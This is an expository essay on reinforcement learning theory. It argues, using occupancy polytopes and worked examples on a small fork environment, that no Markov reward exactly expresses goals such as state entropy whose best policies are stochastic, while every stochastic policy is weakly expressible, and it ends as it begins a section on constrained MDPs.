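# Stochastic optimal policies as evidence that no Markov reward expresses a goal

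## Rewards, policies and how often each action is taken

If an agent can always see the current state of a finite environment, some rule that picks one fixed action in each state will earn it at least as much reward as any rule that picks actions at random. Yet some goals, such as visiting all the states as evenly as possible, seem to require random choices.

The puzzle comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. Much of the field works under what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of such a signal (Sutton, quoted in Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*). Several researchers see the puzzle as a counterexample. If a goal requires random choices, and maximizing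 reward never does, then perhaps no reward expresses the goal. Judging that inference takes some mathematics about what a reward can and cannot distinguish, most of which follows from one fact about how often a policy takes each action.

### The environment and the policy

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution $\mu$. At each step, the agent sees the current state, acts, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to the next state. "Fully observed" means that the agent sees the state itself rather than partial information about it.

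"Markov" means memoryless. The probability of the next state depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Likewise, a Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action (or on the transition between two states), not on the time or earlier history. A reward for transitions can be replaced by its average over the possible next states without changing any expected total.

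The process runs forever, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The agent's aim is then the largest possible expected return,

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

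where $\pi$ is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one fixed action in each state. A stochastic policy picks actions by chance, with set probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ in each state. A history-dependent policy may also use the time or what happened earlier. In an environment with three states and two actions there are only $2^3 = 8$ deterministic policies, but infinitely many stochastic ones.

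### Return is reward times occupancy

How a policy behaves over the long run fits into one table of numbers, its occupancy measure. For each state-action pair this is the expected discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The powers of $\gamma$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the formula by treating the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ as a probability distribution over time steps. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. If we draw a time step at random from this distribution, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that step.

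Expected return is simply the sum of reward times occupancy. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which changes the scale and nothing else. Write $w_t$ for the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of time step $t$, and $p_t(s,a)$ for the chance that the agent is then in state $s$ taking action $a$. The expected reward at that step is the sum of $p_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, so

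$$J(\pi)=\sum_t w_t\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\sum_t w_t\,p_t(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a).$$

The first step sums the expected rewards of the individual time steps, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and their weights shrink geometrically. The second step groups the terms by state-action pair and relies on the reward being Markov. Because $r(s,a)$ is the same number on every visit to the pair, it can be factored out of the sum over time, leaving the occupancy. A reward that depended on the time or the agent's past could not be factored out.

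Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove the same identity and build on it. (They print the discounted sum from $t=1$, which would make the shares add up to $\gamma$; the constraints they put on occupancies, set out below, fit a sum that starts at 0.)

Policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every Markov reward, even if they choose actions in different ways. Return is also linear in occupancy, so if one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its return is halfway between theirs under any Markov reward.

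Return is not, in general, linear in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent must make two correct choices in a row to reach a prize, and it chooses correctly with probability $p_1$ in the first state and $p_2$ in the second. It reaches the prize with probability $p_1p_2$, which is not linear in $p_1$ and $p_2$ together. The problem becomes linear when it is written in terms of occupancies instead of policies. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, call this the "hidden convexity" of the Markov decision process.

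### Which occupancies are possible

An agent cannot spend its time just anywhere, because it has to get there first. The occupancy of a state must equal what flows into it:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,d(s',a')\qquad\text{for every state } s,$$

with every $d(s,a)$ at least 0. To derive the equation, split the sum over time into its first step and the rest. The first step contributes $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, the chance of starting in $s$ with its weight. Every later visit to $s$ comes from some pair $(s',a')$ one step before, and that one step costs a factor $\gamma$. Adding the equations up over all states shows that the total occupancy is 1, so there is no need to impose that separately.

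These flow constraints are linear equations, one for each state. Together with the requirement that no share is negative, they define a convex set with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. Convex means that any weighted average of two points in the set is also in the set.

So far this shows that every policy's occupancy measure lies in the polytope. The converse holds too, and one can read the policy straight off the numbers. Given a point $d$ of the polytope, set

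$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}$$

wherever the denominator is positive, and choose freely in states with no occupancy. This policy has occupancy $d$. Once the action probabilities are in place, the flow constraints become a system with as many equations as unknown state occupancies, and because $\gamma$ is below 1 the system has exactly one solution. Both $d$ and the policy's own occupancy solve it, so they agree.

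Szepesvári shows that the same argument covers history-dependent policies. The derivation of the flow constraints used only the environment's transition probabilities, so the constraints also hold for an agent that remembers its past. The occupancy of a history-dependent policy therefore lies in the same polytope, and we can recover from it a memoryless policy, possibly stochastic, with the same occupancy. This means that memory doesn't help an agent collect a Markov reward or achieve any other goal that depends only on occupancy.

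### Why one fixed action per state is enough

The first half of the puzzle rests on a theorem that for every Markov reward in a finite, fully observed environment, some deterministic policy is optimal. The theorem has two standard proofs, and each makes clear something that is hard to see in the other.

The geometric proof uses the fact that every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners. Return is linear, so the return at any point is the same weighted average of the corners' returns. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some corner is optimal. The proof must still show that corners belong to deterministic policies.

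Suppose a policy $\pi$ reaches some state $i$ and randomizes there, and let $b$ be one of the actions it sometimes takes in $i$. We can split $\pi$ into two policies. In $i$, $\pi_1$ always takes $b$, while $\pi_2$ never does and chooses among the remaining actions in the same proportions as $\pi$. Both match $\pi$ in every other state. Both still reach $i$, since they behave exactly as $\pi$ does until they first arrive there. Their occupancies $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ, since only $d_1$ gives any weight to the pair $(i,b)$.

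The average $\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha)d_2$ also lies in the polytope, and the policy recovered from it agrees with $\pi$ outside $i$. In $i$, that policy's probability of taking $b$ rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ does, so for some $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 the policy is exactly $\pi$. (This $\alpha$ usually differs from the probability that $\pi$ gives to $b$, because one of the two policies being averaged may return to $i$ more often than the other.) At that $\alpha$ the average is the occupancy of $\pi$, which therefore lies strictly between two other points of the polytope and cannot be a corner.

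Conversely, the occupancy of a deterministic policy is always a corner. Suppose it were an average of two other occupancies. Since no share is negative, both must be zero wherever it is zero. The policies that produce them therefore take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so all three occupancies are equal, which is a contradiction.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the correspondence in a different order. A corner is by definition the only optimum of some reward, and some deterministic policy is optimal for that reward, so the corner belongs to a deterministic policy. This proof is shorter, but it assumes the theorem that a deterministic optimal policy exists, so it cannot also prove that theorem. The split also holds without discounting, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision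 Processes* (2026) contains a version for long-run averages. The link between corners and determinism extends to some infinite environments. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) covers a broad class of infinite state spaces, without discounting and with one state that the process never leaves. It proves that each finite occupation measure that is not an average of others comes from a deterministic policy.

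The second proof works state by state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return available from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best available to an agent that takes action $a$ in $s$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equations:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The second equation shows why randomizing doesn't help. An agent that randomizes its first action gets an average of the values $Q^*(s,a)$, which is no larger than the largest of them.

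Consider then the greedy policy, which takes in each state one action with the highest $Q^*$ and breaks ties in any fixed way. Call its action $g(s)$. By the Bellman equations,

$$V^*(s)=r(s,g(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,g(s))\,V^*(s').$$

The greedy policy's return satisfies the same equation, because its return from $s$ is its immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The equation has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions were $\delta$, the right-hand sides would differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, and since $\gamma < 1$, $\delta$ must be 0. The greedy policy therefore achieves $V^*$, and it is deterministic.

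This proof establishes slightly more than the geometric one. The polytope depends on the starting distribution $\mu$, and the geometric proof does not rule out that its best corner does too. The greedy policy is optimal in the sense Belomestny and colleagues use, meaning that it is best from every starting state.

### The whole set of optimal policies

The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but not that all of them are. The points where a linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope form a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a larger flat piece, or the whole polytope if all policies are equally good under the reward. If two corners are optimal, every point on the line segment between them is optimal too.

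In terms of actions the face has a simple description. Combining the Bellman equations with the flow constraints gives the amount by which a policy falls short of the best:

$$J^*-J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

Each bracket is the expected return lost by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. No bracket is negative, and a bracket is zero exactly when the action is optimal in that state. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if it spends no time on suboptimal actions, regardless of how it divides its time among the optimal ones.

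Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state the result in terms of a policy's support, the actions to which it gives positive probability in each state. The optimal policies are those whose support contains only optimal actions. Strictly, the formula above constrains a policy only in the states it reaches. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two policies that differ only in a state the agent can never enter. The two policies tie under every reward, so no reward can make one of them the only optimal policy.

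Another of their examples shows how describing policies by their actions limits the sets of policies that a reward can single out. There are two states and two actions, and a designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. Two deterministic policies do this. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal.

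Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that for any choice of a nonempty set of allowed actions in each state, there is a Markov reward whose optimal policies are exactly those that take only allowed actions in the states they reach. The reward is 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. A Markov reward can therefore fix which actions are allowed in each state, but not the proportions in which the agent takes them.

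### The fork

We can see all of this in a very small environment. The agent begins in a state called start and chooses between two actions, left and right. Left leads to the left state, right leads to the right state, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it enters. The discount factor is 0.9.

There is only one choice to make, so a policy amounts to one number $q$, the probability of going left. The agent is in start at time 0 and never again, which gives start an occupancy of $1-\gamma = 0.1$. The remaining 0.9 goes to whichever branch the agent picked. On average, then,

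$$d(\text{start})=0.1,\qquad d(\text{left})=0.9q,\qquad d(\text{right})=0.9(1-q).$$

The left state's occupancy of $0.9q$ satisfies the flow constraint. The inflow is $0.9\times0.1q = 0.09q$ from the start state and $0.9\times0.9q = 0.81q$ from the left state itself, which add up to $0.9q$. Occupancies are averages over many runs, so with $q=\tfrac12$ each branch has an occupancy of 0.45 even though no single run visits both.

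The polytope here is a line segment, with the two deterministic policies, $q=0$ and $q=1$, at its ends. If the reward depends only on the state, say $r_S$ in start, $r_L$ on the left and $r_R$ on the right, then

$$J(q)=0.1\,r_S+0.9\,r_R+0.9\,(r_L-r_R)\,q.$$

A separate reward for the choice itself adds 0.1 times the difference between the two actions' rewards to the slope, but the value is still a straight line in $q$, as it is for any Markov reward. If the line slopes up, only $q=1$ is optimal, and if it slopes down, only $q=0$ is. If it is flat, every $q$ from 0 to 1 is optimal, including $q=\tfrac12$.

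### Three meanings of "express"

Suppose someone has a goal that is not given as a reward, such as maximizing state entropy, a measure of how evenly visits are spread over the states. The goal ranks the policies from worse to better. If the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, whether some Markov reward expresses the goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate distinguish three possible meanings.

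- Weak expression: the reward makes the goal's best policy optimal, possibly tied with others.
- Exact expression: the reward's optimal policies are exactly the goal's best policies.
- Ranking expression: the reward ranks all policies, good and bad, as the goal does.

Each meaning is at least as demanding as the one before it. A reward that reproduces the whole ranking also makes exactly the right policies optimal, and a reward that does this makes the goal's best policy optimal. Abel and colleagues use close variants of the last two meanings, one for sets of acceptable policies and one for orderings of policies, but apply them only to deterministic policies. Their impossibility result for the designer with two states and two actions therefore doesn't depend on stochastic policies.

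## The argument that a stochastic optimum rules out a Markov reward

People who hold that some goals lie beyond every Markov reward usually have exact expression in mind. Their argument goes as follows.

1. For every Markov reward in a finite, fully observed environment, at least one deterministic policy is optimal.
2. For some goals, every deterministic policy falls short of the best.
3. A reward expresses a goal only if its optimal policies are exactly the goal's best policies.
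4. Therefore, no Markov reward expresses those goals.

The conclusion follows because any reward has a deterministic optimal policy that is not among the goal's best, so the reward's optimal policies and the goal's best policies are different sets. Premise 1 is the theorem of the previous section, which *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) also derives from the corners of a polytope. Premise 3 is a reasonable choice about how to define "express", because if weak expression were enough, a reward of zero everywhere would make every policy optimal and so express every goal. Premise 2 is a factual claim about particular goals in particular environments, and it needs the most checking.

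Zahavy and colleagues give the argument in the two-line proof of their Lemma 1. They study goals of minimizing a convex function of the occupancy measure, or equivalently maximizing a concave one. According to the lemma, for some environment and some convex function, no Markov reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as that function. Their proof is that every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy is optimal when the function is negative entropy.

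Zahavy and colleagues recast the goal as a game in which an adversary sets the rewards and the agent maximizes them. The lemma shows that it can fail to find the adversary's best reward once and then solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with it. In their abstract, they state that stationary rewards cannot formulate convex goals, without limiting the claim to some convex goals. That is too strong, because linear functions are convex, so the class includes every ordinary reward.

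Skalse and Abate observe that, in an environment with a single state, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If a policy that uses all three actions is optimal, then each action is optimal, so always playing rock is optimal too. We can check this in the game itself by treating the opponent as part of the environment and giving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, every policy averages 0. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper earns 0.25 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so always playing paper is the only optimal policy.

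The smallest case has one state, two actions and one step. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) use it in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* to show that a concave goal can have a stochastic policy as its only optimum. Their goal is the entropy of the action. For any $p \neq 1/2$, taking the first action with probability $p$ gives the same entropy as taking it with probability $1-p$. The even split is the average of these two policies, and because entropy is strictly concave, it has higher entropy than either.

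### State entropy on the fork

The goal of visiting states as evenly as possible comes from Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, who asked what an agent should learn to do in an environment that gives it no reward. Their main proposal is to maximize the entropy of the state occupancies,

$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s),\qquad d(s)=\sum_a d(s,a).$$

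With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats.

On the fork, the occupancies are 0.1 for start, $0.9q$ for left and $0.9(1-q)$ for right. Substituting them gives

$$H(q)=0.325+0.9\,h(q),\qquad h(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The constant is the entropy of a 10/90 split, and it is the same for every policy because every policy spends a tenth of its discounted time in start. The other term is zero when the agent always goes the same way and largest when it goes each way half the time. Both deterministic policies therefore score 0.325 nats, and the even split scores $0.325+0.9\times0.693=0.949$.

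Under any Markov reward, return is linear in $q$, so the even split can be optimal only if every $q$ is. The two deterministic policies would then be optimal too, even though they are the worst for someone who wants high entropy.

The same problem arises if the designer counts any $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6 as good enough and any other $q$ as bad. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a natural standard for such cases, under which every good policy must earn strictly more than every bad one, though the good ones needn't tie. They apply it only to sets of deterministic policies, but no Markov reward on the fork meets it for this stochastic set either. Expected reward is a straight line in $q$, so one of the bad policies $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ always earns at least as much as every good policy.

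### Matching a 70/30 target

Distribution matching leads to the same result without the symmetry. Suppose the agent should divide its time between the branches 70 to 30. Start takes its tenth regardless, so the target is 0.1 for start, 0.63 for left and 0.27 for right. Lin and colleagues score imitation of an expert by the squared distance between occupancies. Used here on the three states, that measure gives

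$$(0.9q-0.63)^2+\big(0.9(1-q)-0.27\big)^2=1.62\,(q-0.7)^2.$$

The distance is zero at $q=0.7$ and positive everywhere else. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target, another measure Hazan and colleagues mention, is also zero only at $q=0.7$. The table compares both goals with the return under a reward of 1 in the left state and 0 elsewhere.

| Probability of left, $q$ | State entropy (higher is better) | Squared distance to 70/30 (lower is better) | Return with reward 1 on the left |
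|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.794 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 0.259 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.065 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.90 |

No reward makes the last column peak in the middle. A reward can make $q=0.7$ optimal only by making the column constant, which also loses part of the goal's ranking. Always going left is much closer to the target than always going right (0.146 against 0.794), but under such a reward the two are equally good.

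### The general case

The reasoning from the one-decision fork applies to any finite environment. If a goal has exactly one best occupancy measure $d^*$, and $d^*$ is not a corner of the occupancy polytope, then no Markov reward expresses the goal exactly or reproduces its ranking.

For the proof, note that a point that is not a corner lies strictly between two other points of the polytope. So $d^*=\alpha d_1+(1-\alpha)d_2$ for some $d_1\neq d_2$ and some $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Take any reward that makes $d^*$ optimal, and write $J(d)$ for the return of an occupancy measure $d$. Because return is linear,

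$$\alpha\,\big[J(d^*)-J(d_1)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\big[J(d^*)-J(d_2)\big]=0.$$

Since $d^*$ is optimal, neither bracket is negative, so both are zero. Then $d_1$ and $d_2$ are also optimal under the reward, although the goal ranks them below $d^*$. Therefore no reward can rank all policies as the goal does, because such a reward would make $d^*$ the only optimum.

This proof uses only linearity. The proof of Lemma 1 also uses the theorem that a deterministic optimum exists, but it covers goals with several best occupancy measures, as long as none comes from a deterministic policy.

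The tie also includes more policies than the proof requires. If a reward makes $d^*$ optimal, then every policy that uses only the actions $d^*$ uses in each state is also optimal, and some of those policies are deterministic.

Lin and colleagues also give a shorter argument that fixed rewards are insufficient. Concave goals are in general nonlinear in occupancy, so no expected sum of fixed rewards equals them. This is true of the scores, but a nonlinear score can still rank policies exactly as a reward does. For example, if $J$ is the return under some reward, then $-e^{-J}$ is concave and nonlinear in occupancy, but it puts all policies in the same order as $J$. A stochastic optimum is better evidence because it concerns which policies score highest, and no increasing transformation of the score can change that.

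### Does the goal need chance?

Strict concavity does not guarantee premise 2. A strictly concave goal has only one best occupancy measure, but it may be a corner. If an agent should imitate an expert who never randomizes, the closest match is the expert's own deterministic policy. The best occupancy measure can also be a corner when no policy can reach the target. Suppose the target on the fork is 99% left, 1% right and no time in start. The squared distance is then smallest at $q=1.04$, which is not a probability, so the best policy is to always go left.

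A policy can maximize state entropy only if it visits every state that any policy can reach. Suppose a policy never visits some state $s$ that another policy does visit. Mixing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the second policy's occupancy into the first's adds visits to $s$, which raise the entropy by an amount on the order of $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Any loss from the states already visited is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the gain is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Each deterministic policy on the fork misses a branch, so neither can be best. In some other environments, a deterministic policy can visit every reachable state.

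The environment can supply the randomness instead of the policy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyzes an environment much like the fork, with a start state and two states that the agent never leaves. One action always leads to the same one of these two states, and the other leads to either with equal probability. If the agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its state entropy is $h(\gamma)+\gamma\,h\big(\tfrac{1+p}{2}\big)$. This is highest at $p=0$, so the best policy is deterministic and always takes the random action. With $\gamma=0.9$, its entropy is 0.949 nats, the same as for the even split on the fork. A reward of 1 for the random action expresses this goal in every sense, since both the entropy and the return fall steadily as $p$ rises.

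Whether the goal requires randomizing also depends on whether it scores individual runs or their average. Each run on the fork visits only one branch, so its occupancies are 0.1 and 0.9 and its entropy is 0.325 nats for every $q$. The even split reaches 0.949 only because the goal takes the entropy of occupancies averaged over many runs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this convention to the literature on convex goals, which scores policies as if over infinitely many trials. If a designer instead averaged the entropies of individual runs, every policy on the fork would score 0.325 and randomizing would gain nothing.

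In a ring of three states where the agent can either stay or move to the next state at each step, a deterministic policy can visit every state in a single run. An agent that always moves spends a third of its time in each state in the long run. Without discounting, its state entropy is $\ln 3\approx1.099$ nats, the maximum for three states. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes always moving the only optimal policy.

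Circling isn't the only best policy for the goal. An agent that moves on with probability one half in every state also spends a third of its time in each. The two policies have the same state occupancies but different state-action occupancies, so any mixture of them has the same state entropy. State entropy is therefore not strictly concave over state-action pairs, and more than one occupancy measure can maximize it.

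Discounting can make randomizing slightly better than circling on the ring. With a discount of 0.9 and a fixed first state, circling gives occupancies of 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, because earlier visits count for more. The entropy is then 1.095 nats. An agent can make the occupancies exactly equal by always leaving the first state, leaving the second with probability 8/9 and leaving the third with probability 7/9. Other policies also equalize the occupancies, but all of them randomize, so Lemma 1's reasoning applies even though the best occupancy measure isn't unique. Randomizing raises the entropy by only 0.004 nats, and it has no advantage if the first state is equally likely to be any of the three.

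### State entropy and state-action entropy

Zahavy and colleagues cite Hazan and colleagues for the goal of pure exploration, but the two groups write down different entropies. Hazan and colleagues sum over states. Zahavy and colleagues sum over state-action pairs, and this is the entropy in the proof of Lemma 1. The two are related by

$$H(s,a)=H(s)+\sum_s d(s)\,H\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the entropy over pairs, $H(s)$ the entropy over states and $H(\pi(\cdot|s))$ the entropy of the agent's choice in state $s$. The extra term credits the agent for randomizing its actions, whether or not that takes it anywhere new. On the undiscounted ring, circling scores 1.099 nats on this measure, while moving on half the time scores $\ln 6\approx1.792$.

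For state-action entropy, premise 2 holds in almost every environment. The argument about unvisited states also applies to state-action pairs, so an optimal policy must use every pair that any policy can reach. A deterministic policy cannot do that if some reachable state offers two actions. This entropy is also strictly concave over pairs, so the best occupancy measure is unique. Therefore, no Markov reward exactly expresses state-action entropy in any environment where the agent has a choice to make. Lemma 1 is only the claim that there is some environment where no Markov reward expresses the goal, and the fork is an example for either entropy. The broader result for state-action entropy doesn't carry over to the goal of covering the states evenly.

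### The claim with its conditions

The argument shows that, in a finite, fully observed environment, if none of a goal's best policies is deterministic, then no Markov reward has exactly those policies as its optima, and none ranks all policies as the goal does. The converse is false, because there are also goals with deterministic optima that no Markov reward can express. In some constrained problems, where the agent must keep a second total within a limit, every optimal policy is stochastic.

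The claim covers exact and ranking expression but not weak expression. This difference matters in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, where Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) apply Lemma 1 to inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. In their example, a ship's captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, through waters where sharks carry a penalty of 100. Knowing that mistakes are likely, the captain takes a route with more room for error to the middle port. The standard method collects all rewards under which the observed behavior is optimal. It misses the captain's true reward, because the only policy that maximizes that reward is to sail straight to the best port. Çelikok and colleagues take the lemma to mean that no Markov reward can produce some of these behaviors. But the standard method allows ties, so its collection always contains at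 least the reward that is zero everywhere. The captain's case shows that the true reward can be missing from the collection, not that no reward fits.

The environment must also stay fixed, including its states, actions and discount factor. Adding a coin-flipping action to the fork, for example, would let a deterministic policy reach the highest state entropy. Finally, the claim concerns a learner that only maximizes reward. If every policy on the fork earns the same return, a learner that breaks ties with a fair coin will go left half the time, but the even split comes from the coin, not the reward.

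## The reply that a suitable reward exists but cannot fix the probabilities

Every stochastic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. A defender of rewards can therefore accept the whole argument about stochastic optima and still reply that each of these goals has a suitable reward, at least in the sense of weak expression.

The reward is Skalse and Abate's, which gives 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other, with the actions of the goal's best policy $\pi$ as the allowed ones. $\pi$ earns exactly 0 and no policy can earn more, so $\pi$ is optimal. If the goal's best policy uses memory, the memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure can take its place.

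Skalse and Abate remark that a Markov reward can express any task that consists only of making a memoryless, deterministic policy optimal. The reward above shows that the policy needs to be deterministic only if it must be the only optimal one.

Under this reward, the return of any other policy (scaled by $1-\gamma$, as before) is minus the share of time it spends on actions that $\pi$ never takes. Every policy that takes only $\pi$'s actions therefore ties with $\pi$ at 0, whatever probabilities it gives them. The reward fixes the support of $\pi$ but not its probabilities. No Markov reward can fix the probabilities, because these ties arise under any reward that makes $\pi$ optimal.

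### How much the reward leaves open

In each state $\pi$ visits, the reward leaves open one proportion for every action $\pi$ uses beyond the one a deterministic policy would need. A state where $\pi$ uses three actions, for example, has two free proportions. If $m$ is the total number of free proportions across these states, then the policies that tie with $\pi$ form a face of dimension $m$ in the occupancy polytope.

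In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum prove that the occupancy of $\pi$ is a weighted average of the occupancies of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies, each using only actions that $\pi$ uses. They also show how to order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. On the fork, the even split uses one extra action, so $m=1$ and the two deterministic policies are always left and always right.

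The loss is greatest when $\pi$ uses every available action in every state that any policy can reach. Every policy then chooses only actions that $\pi$ also uses, so a reward that makes $\pi$ optimal makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate call such a reward trivial. The policy that maximizes state-action entropy uses every action, so only trivial rewards make it optimal.

A trivial reward need not look trivial. By the Bellman equations, all policies tie exactly when there is some function $V$ of the state such that

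$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every action in every reachable state. On the fork, suppose the agent earns 1 at every step in the left state and nothing in the right state, but receives 9 at the start for choosing right. With a discount of 0.9, the stream of ones is worth 10 when the agent arrives and 9 when it chooses. Both branches are worth 9, so every $q$ is optimal.

If $\pi$ leaves some actions unused, the reward can be informative. Suppose we add a middle branch to the fork, and the agent should go left half the time, right half the time and never take the middle. The polytope is now a triangle with one corner for each branch. With a reward of −1 for choosing the middle and 0 for everything else, the optimal points are exactly those on the edge between left and right. The table compares this reward with the squared distance from the target occupancies, which are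 0.1 for start, 0.45 for left, 0.45 for right and 0 for the middle.

| Left / middle / right | Squared distance from target (lower is better) | Return under the 0/−1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 49% / 2% / 49% | 0.0005 | −0.002 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.405 | 0 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 1.215 | −0.1 |

The reward correctly ranks the middle branch last. But it also ranks always going left above the policy in the second row, even though that policy almost matches the target. The reward is enough for a designer who only wants to keep the agent out of the middle, but it expresses only half of the goal if the designer also cares about the split.

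### The gradient of the goal as a reward

Concave goals lead to a similar reward by another route. Let $F$ be a differentiable concave function that scores occupancy measures, and let $d^*$ be the achievable occupancy measure with the highest score. If we move from $d^*$ slightly toward another achievable occupancy measure $d$, the score changes at the rate

$$\sum_{s,a} r^*(s,a)\,\big[d(s,a)-d^*(s,a)\big],\qquad r^*(s,a)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}\bigg|_{d=d^*}.$$

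This rate cannot be positive, because then a small enough move would improve on the best score. So $\sum r^*d\le\sum r^*d^*$ for every achievable $d$. If we treat the partial derivatives $r^*(s,a)$ as a Markov reward, the two sides are returns, so $d^*$ is optimal.

The converse holds when the goal is concave. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangent, so an occupancy measure that is optimal under the gradient taken at that same measure is also optimal for the goal.

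For state entropy, the gradient reward is $r^*(s)=-\ln d^*(s)-1$, which is higher for states the agent visits less. At the even split on the fork, this reward is about 1.303 in start and −0.201 in each branch. Since both branches give the same reward, every $q$ is optimal, as the general result implies.

The reward has to be the gradient at the optimum itself. If a designer takes the gradient at $q=0.7$ instead, the left state gives a reward of −0.538 and the right state 0.309, so the only optimal policy is to always go right. The same is true at $q=0.51$, where the right state's reward is only slightly higher. The gradient points in the direction of improvement, but an agent that maximizes it as a fixed reward goes past the even split and always goes right.

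So the designer must already know $d^*$ to use the gradient reward, and anyone who knows $d^*$ can read the best policy from it. The 0/−1 reward requires knowing only which actions the best policy uses. It can also exclude actions that the gradient reward doesn't. In the example with a middle branch, the target is achievable, so the squared distance and its gradient are both zero at the optimum. The gradient reward is therefore zero everywhere and doesn't exclude the middle branch.

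The gradient is more useful when it changes with behavior. In policy-gradient methods for concave goals, as Lin and colleagues explain, it acts as a reward that depends on the current policy, so the learner has to keep estimating it from current occupancies. They also mention work that connects concave goals to mean-field games, which model populations so large that no single member affects the total. Suppose each member of such a population faces the fork and receives as its reward the gradient of state entropy at the population's average occupancy. If most members go left, going right gives a higher reward. Once half go each way, each member is indifferent between the branches, but if many switched to the same one, its reward would fall, whereas a fixed reward would stay the same.

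### A constrained problem

Goals with constraints have the same difficulty, even without entropy. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent collects several rewards and must maximize the expected return from one of them, $r_0$, while keeping the returns from the others above given thresholds. A car's software, for example, might have to maximize comfort subject to minimum levels of safety and efficiency.

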